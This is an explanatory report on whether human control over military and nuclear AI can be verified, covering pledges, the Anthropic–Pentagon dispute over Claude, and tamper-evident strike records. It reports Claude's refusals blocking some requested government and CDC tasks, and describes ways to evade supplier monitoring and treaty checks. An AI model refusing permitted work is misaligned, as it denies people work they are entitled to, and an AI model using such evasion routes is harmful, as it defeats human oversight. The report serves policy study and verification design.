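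An army can plant false targets in an exercise to test whether officers catch them. It can't responsibly do this among live targets, because a missed one might kill somebody. Testers could label a school as a barracks, include a recent image that shows the playground, and count how many officers reject the target. They should also include genuine military sites, to measure how often officers wrongly reject those. If 40 officers each review one mislabelled school and 12 reject it, the catch rate is 30 per cent, which would be strong evidence that approval alone doesn't protect schools.

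Officers may be more careful in war than in a test, because lives are at stake, or less careful after 12 hours under fire. Testers could reproduce some of the pressure by using the same pace, screens and staffing as a real operation. The Senate text would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, and the office could test the systems' human reviewers at the same time. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

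## Can a pledge of human control over nuclear launch be checked?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. None has agreed with the others on how to implement or enforce it. An inspector of ordinary military targeting could compare thousands of approvals with what the officers had read. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so an inspector of nuclear command has to examine the people and systems that would produce a launch decision, rather than past decisions.

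### The wording of the pledges

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their paper did not mention AI, as the retired US general Jack Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The word "informing" matters most for AI because it extends the promise to the people who tell a leader that missiles are on the way.

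Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that President Biden's aides had hoped to keep AI out of American and Chinese nuclear command systems altogether, but an early attempt led to no formal talks. In May 2024 an American official was still asking China and Russia to match the allies' pledge (The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*). That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

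Their text is much narrower. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the text does not cover AI use within nuclear command, control and communications. Software could detect an attack, judge it to be real and draw up possible responses, and a president who picked one of them would still satisfy the text. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* observes that the text was also not a formal agreement.

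Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 covers how a launch decision is carried out, whereas the Biden-Xi text covers only the decision itself. Under the section, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". An officer turning a launch key is one such action, so the section is easier to verify than the other texts, but it doesn't cover how the President reached the decision.

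| Statement | Warning and advice | Decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Assumed to be human | Covered if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| US defence act for 2025, Section 1638 | Not covered | Assumed to be the President's | Covered |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Unclear | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons stay under human control |
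| India, February 2026 | Unclear | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Human judgement is "decisive" | Unclear |
| US report to the 2026 nuclear treaty conference | Covered | Assumed to be the President's | Covered |

China's phrase would be the easiest to satisfy without any human judgement, because a leader can take responsibility for a launch that a machine chose, just as a bank can take responsibility for a refusal that nobody read. The American report of 2026 promises that "in all cases" a human will be "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions. But it omits the earlier words "all actions critical to" those decisions, so one person somewhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy it.

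Governments have not agreed on what any of these terms mean. Russia has argued against putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they are undefined. Its own wording, that human judgement plays a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", is at least as vague. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement on keeping human control, but states and experts view it differently.

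### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that the AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

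Taken literally, Bessent's first phrase means that the machine makes the decision and a person is somehow involved. Novak, the loan officer who confirms refusals without reading them, is involved in this sense in every refusal. Bessent's reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would presumably count as a major action.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. An inspector would therefore have to work from one minister's description, without a common text.

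At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. Such a channel could help if one side's warning software failed and the other needed to know quickly that no attack was under way. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

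### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control covers more than one leader's order. American doctrine, as Shanahan explains it, divides it into five functions. Force management means keeping weapons and crews ready. Planning means preparing possible strikes, and situation monitoring means watching for attacks and tracking potential targets. Decision-making includes the assessment and consultation before an order, and force direction means carrying the order out.

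A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. Some states plan for "launch on warning", firing their own missiles before the enemy's arrive. If the flight takes 30 minutes, satellites and staff might use five to detect and assess the attack, and aides another five to reach the leader and explain the options. Transmitting the order and launching the missiles might take eight, which would leave the leader 12 minutes to decide. Shanahan notes that in other crises a leader may have days or weeks to deliberate.

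In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear command systems or procedures. He thought AI was almost certain to enter surrounding systems such as intelligence sensors and conventional planning tools. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, helping it to interpret large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander's statement. The statement doesn't show that AI helps to decide on launches, since the command has many other tasks, but some of that data could reach the people who inform the President.

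An inspector would struggle even to list the relevant systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others feed information into them. To apply the 2022 pledge, someone would have to decide which of these are "critical to informing" a decision.

### When the advice settles the outcome

Suppose the chance of an attack beginning on a given night is 1 in 100,000. A satellite network detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the alarm is real is about 1 per cent, because false alarms are a hundred times as common as attacks. If an equally reliable radar network, whose errors are independent of the satellite network's, also reports missiles, the chance rises to about 91 per cent.

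Now suppose the second report comes from an AI that has analysed the same satellite data. The AI may well repeat the satellites' mistake, in which case the leader has heard two warnings but the chance of a real attack is still about 1 per cent. The leader could order a launch after careful thought and still be wrong, because of an error that nobody involved could see.

The United States has long sought confirmation of an attack from both satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radars, which track the missile. An AI that combined the two into a single probability of attack might be more accurate than the staff, but officers could no longer use one sensor to check the other. A domestic auditor could verify whether the raw radar data still reach the duty officers without passing through the model.

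The model would have little real data to learn from. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang warn that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks. The software could learn patterns that exist only in the simulations and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

AI can also influence the decision through the list of options. Kimball describes leaders receiving a list of possible counterstrikes devised by algorithms, with little time to act. If every option listed is a strike, a president who would have preferred to wait has to come up with that option alone. A government could test this effect by running the same exercise with participants randomly assigned lists written by staff or by AI, then comparing their choices.

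### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983 when the computers reported an American missile launch. They soon reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

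David Hoffman recounts the episode in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the end of the Cold War arms race. Petrov expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so only five made little sense. He knew the warning system well and did not fully trust it, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later put the odds of a real attack at about even. His judgement depended on knowledge the computers had not given him and on being willing to take the blame if he was wrong.

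Petrov had no authority to order a launch, only a duty to inform the people who did. The Biden-Xi text would let a state replace him with software, as long as a leader still gave the order. The American, British and French text would probably not allow this, because his assessment was critical to informing the decision. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched if he had confirmed the attack, since they might have waited for the radars to confirm it too.

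Petrov's case would also be hard to audit. He said afterwards that his superiors had reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm, so one of the best-known examples of a human overruling a machine was poorly recorded. He also told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and the duty roster would still have shown a human in the loop.

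### Perimeter

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed Soviet leaders. According to Hoffman, the leaders would activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but did not adopt it.

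Western readers learned about Perimeter in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it in the New York Times. For about eight years before that, a rival that didn't know the system existed could not have asked whether it complied with a pledge of human control. Some later accounts described it as fully automatic, and outsiders could not inspect the bunker to check. A satellite might have detected a test rocket taking off, but not whether an officer or a computer had launched it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

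If Hoffman's description is right, Perimeter arguably satisfies the Biden-Xi wording, since officers make the final decision. But they would be in a bunker, cut off from their superiors, with almost no information except sensor data. Russia's 2026 statement refers to strict oversight by the country's highest leadership. Perimeter is designed for use when those leaders are dead, so their oversight could consist only of having switched the system on.

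### What a government can check at home

Governments already have ways to check that people carry out a launch. In an American missile silo complex, two officers must turn their keys together, and a second crew elsewhere normally must do the same. Many warheads also have coded locks. An inspector can test the locks, watch crews in exercises and check whether any computer could send the same signal as a key turn. With full access, a government could establish with reasonable confidence that its missiles need human action to launch, which is what Section 1638 describes.

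These safeguards reveal almost nothing about how the decision to launch is made. Launch crews check that an order is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training for a launch crew, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. The two-person rule does not apply to the President, who can order a launch without anybody's consent. If an AI persuaded the President to launch, no second person would have the power to refuse.

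Exercises can test a commander's judgement. Organisers could show the commander a false warning, together with evidence against it, and record whether the commander rejects it. But senior leaders have little time for exercises, so the results would be imprecise. If a commander faced eight false warnings in four years and rejected six, the rejection rate would be 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 41 to 93 per cent.

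False warnings, like false targets, are too dangerous to plant in a live system. In November 1979, data from a training scenario appeared on the live American warning system as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. The check worked because they could still read the sensors without relying on the faulty display.

Audits can fail for more ordinary reasons. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating. The tests had made the crews look excellent without showing how well they knew their work. An audit of how officers handle AI advice would need the same secrecy and independence as one at a bank.

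### What a rival can see

A rival government normally sees none of this. Satellites can count missile silos and observe test launches, but they can't show who or what wrote a warning assessment. States have strong reasons to keep this secret, because details of how they authenticate a launch order or combine sensor data could help an enemy imitate the order or deceive the sensors. Inspectors had already lost access under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, before it expired in February 2026. Any technical method for checking AI inside a rival's command system would have to overcome distrust as well as secrecy.

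A rival can see more of the conditions that allow time for judgement. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles cannot launch within minutes, whatever its software recommends. Moving warheads takes vehicles, crews and hours, and satellites might detect the activity. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, partly to reduce the risk of miscalculation. This change would give a rival more confidence that somebody had time for judgement, though it would not prove that a human had exercised it. Submarines are harder to check because they carry their warheads out of sight.

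### Firebreaks, reports and audits

The Arms Control Association has made the most detailed proposals. It wants "firebreaks", barriers that prevent a nuclear launch or escalation without human approval. Klare and Liang would separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise launches and require a person to carry information from one to the other. Kimball would keep AI for warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and would bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or proposing new ones during a war.

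The physical gap is the easiest part to verify. A domestic inspector could trace the cables and try to send a signal across, without judging anyone's state of mind. The gap would prevent a software fault from launching missiles directly, but a person could still copy the AI's conclusion across it without questioning it. The ban on AI targeting would be harder to check, because a planner could ask a model for suggestions on a separate computer and enter the answers by hand.

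In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball also calls for independent audits and for regular reports to a multilateral body of experts on AI in nuclear operations. The reports would let rivals compare definitions and ask about omissions, but a state could leave out its most sensitive systems, as the Soviet Union would surely have left out Perimeter. The proposal doesn't resolve which auditors a rival would trust as independent and a state would also clear to enter its nuclear command posts. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 asks for less, urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep nuclear systems that use AI under human control.

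Shanahan would require American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would help a president notice when two reports rely on the same model, and would let a domestic auditor check whether computer records match the disclosures. But an analyst summarising another's work can leave out the disclosure, and Shanahan warns that AI output may reach nuclear planners without attribution.

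A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, recommends a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear command systems. Brookings proposes that the United States and China hold a continuing exchange, without negotiating, on how each assesses and reduces particular risks. Both proposals could help governments agree on what they would want to verify, though neither would verify the pledge itself. Congress may turn part of the pledge into law through the nuclear clause of the 2027 defence bill.

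### Would any state let a machine launch?

Some critics think the pledges address the wrong risk. Leaders have little reason to give up their most important power to a computer, and the Soviet Union kept officers in Perimeter even though the system was meant for use if its leaders were killed. Shanahan considers automated launch authority a well-understood danger that is relatively easy to prohibit. He worries more about AI that quietly shapes intelligence and creates false confidence in it. On this view, the Biden-Xi text bans something neither side wanted to do, and both remain free to use AI in intelligence, as they are likely to do.

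The record supports much of this criticism, but a state's incentives could change. SIPRI warns that AI could help a country threaten its rivals' nuclear forces, which may push those rivals towards launching on warning. A government that expected to have only three or four minutes to respond might decide that human approval takes too long.

Nuclear threats might also be more credible if an automated system would carry them out. *Out of the Loop* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, found evidence of this in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. Surveys can't show what leaders would do in a real crisis, and Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous.

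A state that automated its launches to frighten rivals would have to tell them, so they would hardly need an inspector to discover the breach. But a state might also automate to reassure itself, and keep this secret. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait.

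## Can the supplier of an AI system enforce limits on its use?

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, so a supplier could in principle act as an outside check on how its AI is used. The supplier knows the model, has a contract with the customer and may run the computers the model runs on. But a contract alone may be hard to enforce, as with the German credit agency's ban on automated use of its scores. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on two limits on the military use of its model Claude, and the US Department of Defense excluded the company from its supply chain.

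### The two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for its commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

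In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive explained his objections to using AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's AI was too unreliable to power them. He objected to mass surveillance regardless of AI's reliability. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's limit on surveillance would therefore have ruled out some uses that are currently legal.

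The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. By that account, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier may forbid such uses.

### The break of 27 February

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with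 it.

The Pentagon set out its formal reasons a few days later in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic's terms restricted the military more than the law does, that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic would have learned about some sensitive uses from such calls, but only those the Pentagon chose to report.

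Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use. Anthropic could not have checked what Claude had done, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

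### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The law in her case covers sabotage by an adversary, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

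The other case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. On 25 September 2026, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. They also held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its terms.

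The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

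The dispute also affected work outside defence. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Yet the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring, according to news reports in the California case.

### What the Pentagon asks of other suppliers

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He told Amodei the next month that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

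In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". A rival's angry memo is weak evidence about how well the layer works. To judge the layer, an outsider would need to know which requests it blocks, who can change it, and whether it can distinguish a strike that an officer has approved from one that software has ordered.

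A supplier's strongest sanction is to stop supplying, which works best when the customer has no other supplier. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from multiple vendors, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). If the Pentagon can switch to another vendor's model, a supplier that withdraws over a forbidden use may not prevent that use.

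### What a supplier can see

Anthropic limits how customers use the commercial version of Claude by training the model to refuse some requests, running software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Monitoring is much weaker for Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. The software gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. The California court called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

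Who runs the model largely determines what a supplier can see and stop. The table also covers open weights, where a company lets anyone download the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Form of delivery | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can do about a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cloud service | Prompts and answers, unless the contract or privacy settings prevent it | Block requests or close the account |
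| Classified network, as with Claude Gov | Neither prompts nor answers | Train refusals in beforehand, withhold the next version or sue |
| Software the customer runs | Only what the software reports back | Train refusals in beforehand, withhold updates or sue |
| Open weights | Nothing, once somebody has downloaded them | Train refusals in beforehand, which users can remove by retraining, or sue over a breach of the licence |

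MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it could not control how the military used its technology. This was a good answer to the charge that it might shut Claude down in the middle of a war, but it also admitted that the company couldn't enforce its two limits. The Pentagon's lawyers later said that real-time access was not their true concern and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted update.

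A model's refusals are the only technical limit that stays in place when the model is moved onto a classified network. They work best when the request reveals the forbidden purpose, but a disease researcher and a weapons maker can ask the same question. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access. Similarly, a request to rank vehicles by how closely they resemble rocket launchers doesn't reveal whether an officer will check the ranking before anyone attacks.

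Anthropic can change what Claude refuses only by training a new version, since it cannot alter a model the Pentagon has already deployed. The appeals court majority thought training new versions still gave the company influence, because the Pentagon cannot rely forever on old models. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, so they could reject one that refused too much.

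### From an answer to an action

Even a supplier that could read every prompt would often not know how the model's answers were used. Suppose three military units each send a model the same 40 images and ask which show rocket launchers. The model picks out the same six each time. In the first unit, an officer checks the six against other intelligence and rejects two. In the second, an officer approves all six in 30 seconds without opening a file. In the third, a script passes the six locations straight to armed drones.

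The supplier's log is identical in all three cases. Only the third unit has used a fully autonomous weapon. The officer in the second rubber-stamped the targets, which Anthropic's limit allows. To tell the units apart, an inspector would need the approval records and the weapons' own logs, which the army or another contractor holds. Staff may also have copied the answer into a briefing or combined it with another model's output.

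A supplier can learn more from a log when the model itself takes the action. The D.C. Circuit describes how the military could deploy Claude to identify a target, determine that the conditions for attack are met, and launch a weapon. That system's log would contain the launch command, and a supplier that could read the log might see that nobody had approved the launch. An army could hide this from the supplier by giving the command a harmless name or leaving the launch to a separate program.

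A supplier might also be able to recognize mass surveillance from the requests it receives. A request to compile profiles of two million people looks different from a question about one suspect. But an agency could split the work between several accounts or suppliers, and somebody would still have to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass".

### A line at full autonomy

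In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar objects that a limit on fully autonomous weapons treats a human's authorisation as the main safeguard. Villar argues that software that recommends targets can undermine judgement just as much, because it selects the features it has found relevant and presents a finished target without the context an officer needs to judge whether an attack is lawful. For example, civilians who take part in fighting lose their protection only while they do so, and a profile built from someone's past movements cannot establish what that person is doing now. Villar does not call for a ban on AI in war and accepts software that only presents information for people to assess.

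The criticism is right that, under Amodei's definition, a single click of approval takes a weapon out of the category Anthropic refuses. The limit would not have covered the reported use of Claude to help orchestrate 1,000 attacks on Iran in a day, as long as people approved the targets. But Villar goes too far in suggesting that officers who receive machine-made targets cannot gain the necessary context. An officer with enough time and access to the underlying images may well notice that a supposed barracks is a school.

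Anthropic's line is at least fairly clear. An engineer with access to a weapon can test whether it will select and attack a target without any human action. An employee who saw it do so could recognise the breach and report it without judging how carefully an officer was thinking. A contract that required "meaningful" review would address Villar's objection better on paper, but Anthropic would have had even less chance of knowing whether the military was complying.

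### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that the law should set the limits, and that the government should decide how to use its tools within them. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the President and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

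This argument is serious because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a commander who relied on several models could face a different set of private rules for each. Amodei himself wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Both sides also agree that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". She and a colleague suggested that this helped to justify treating it as a risk to the military. But Amodei considers its unreliability a reason not to let it fire weapons by itself.

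"Any lawful use" is a weak limit because American law barely specifies how carefully an officer must review a machine's recommendation. The standard in the Pentagon's directive is "appropriate" judgement, and the 2027 defence bill that would write the phrase into law has not passed. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore has no more specific promise to check, and the Pentagon itself makes the initial interpretation of the law.

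Congress has a better claim to information than a supplier does. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and to describe the weapon and the reason in an unclassified notice. The act also requires the Pentagon to develop a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI models. If that process produces a list of approved uses, an inspector with clearance could compare it with the military's logs, which Anthropic has never been able to see.

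## Could rival states check each other's use of AI?

A rival state has neither the contract that a supplier has nor the clearance that a congressional committee has. Arms control has sometimes worked without either, because inspectors could count missiles and measure warheads. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two missiles apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

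According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors can measure uranium enrichment at nuclear plants, but computations in data centres leave no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited ones.

### The same drone with different software

A drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same camera, chips, radio and missile as one that doesn't. An article in Lawfare explains that the drone's code determines whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or absent. Traditional verification covers what states produce and acquire, so it could establish how many drones an army owns but not who decides when they fire.

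Inspectors could ask to read the code, but armies would be reluctant to show it, and the findings might soon be out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a state could update its software after the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles. For example, if inspectors found on Monday that all 500 of an army's drones waited for approval, the army could remove that requirement with a software update on Tuesday, and satellite images would show no change.

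An army can also get much of the same effect without touching the code, by ordering its officers to rubber-stamp every target.

### Sealing the record of a strike

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper by the physicists Gubrud and Altmann, proposed checking strikes afterwards instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. Their proposed treaty would require a human to select every target and decide on every attack, and armies to keep evidence that this happened. Altmann has since written in Lawfare that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack by itself.

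Suppose software marks a truck as a rocket launcher, and an operator orders a drone to fire at 14:32:10. The console records the video and other data on the operator's screen, which would include the software's recommendation. A camera films the screen and the operator's hands. The console also records the commands it receives and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, who each have a physical key that the weapon needs to work. The army keeps the part of this record from shortly before the target was selected to the order to fire.

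A device attached to the console then calculates a digital fingerprint of the record and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may study its design. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit occasionally to collect the fingerprints and check that the boxes work, but the army keeps the video.

A second glass box on the drone records that the missile left at 14:32:12. It also receives the console's fingerprint by radio, which shows that this drone was in contact with this console. If the drone had fired before the order, the two times would show it.

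Months later, a neighbouring state alleges that the drone chose the truck by itself. If the evidence justifies an inquiry, the treaty organisation asks the army for the record, recalculates its fingerprint and compares it with the one on file. The army can then show the inquiry selected details of the strike.

The fingerprint, which computer scientists call a cryptographic hash, is the same kind of short code that protects a bank's tamper-evident log. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of a widely used program that turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, so an army could not realistically keep altering a doctored video until its fingerprint matched the original's. Nobody can reconstruct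 the video from its fingerprint either, so the treaty organisation can hold the fingerprint without learning what the operator saw.

Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the organisation's database would get only gibberish. The fingerprints would be unreadable, but their number and times would still show how often an army attacked. To prevent this in a similar scheme, Harack and colleagues suggest that an army combine many fingerprints into one and send it once a day or week.

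### What a matching fingerprint proves

A match proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. The table shows what the treaty organisation would find if an army tried to evade the rule in different ways.

| What the army did | What the treaty organisation would find |
|---|---|
| Edited the record after the strike | A fingerprint that doesn't match |
| Let the drone fire without an order | A shot with no earlier order from a console |
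| Had a script send the order | A matching fingerprint, but perhaps a video with nobody at the controls |
| Had an officer approve without looking | A matching fingerprint and a human hand on the controls |
| Fed the console a staged video | A matching fingerprint, unless inspectors had noticed the tampering |
| Used a drone it had never registered | No record at all |

Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. But a digital fingerprint can only reveal later changes to a video, so it would not expose one that was staged from the start. Harack and colleagues also question whether records stored at a military facility would accurately show what the machine did.

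The record would still provide some evidence of rubber-stamping. As at the loan desks, a very short review would show that nobody had examined the target, but a long one would prove little. The record that the army keeps may also cover too short a period. If software put the truck on a target list three weeks earlier, a record of the last minute omits the step where the mistake probably began.

Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would require far more than a click from the commander, who must have enough information to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". This would rule out much of armies' current use of targeting software. But the glass box cannot show whether the commander met this requirement, because it records what was on the screen, not what persuaded the commander.

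Strikes that leave no record are a bigger problem. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar one. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. All of those weapons programmes came to light or ended before they produced a bomb, but an undeclared drone could kill people before anyone found it. Its victims might know exactly when and where it struck. The lack of a fingerprint for that moment would then count against the attacker, but only if wreckage or radar data showed whose drone it was.

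*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) also raises the possibility of opening some records at random. Suppose an army has sealed 1,000 records, and 20 of them show an approval within two seconds. Inspectors who opened 50 would have about a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 20, but they could not find a strike that no box had recorded.

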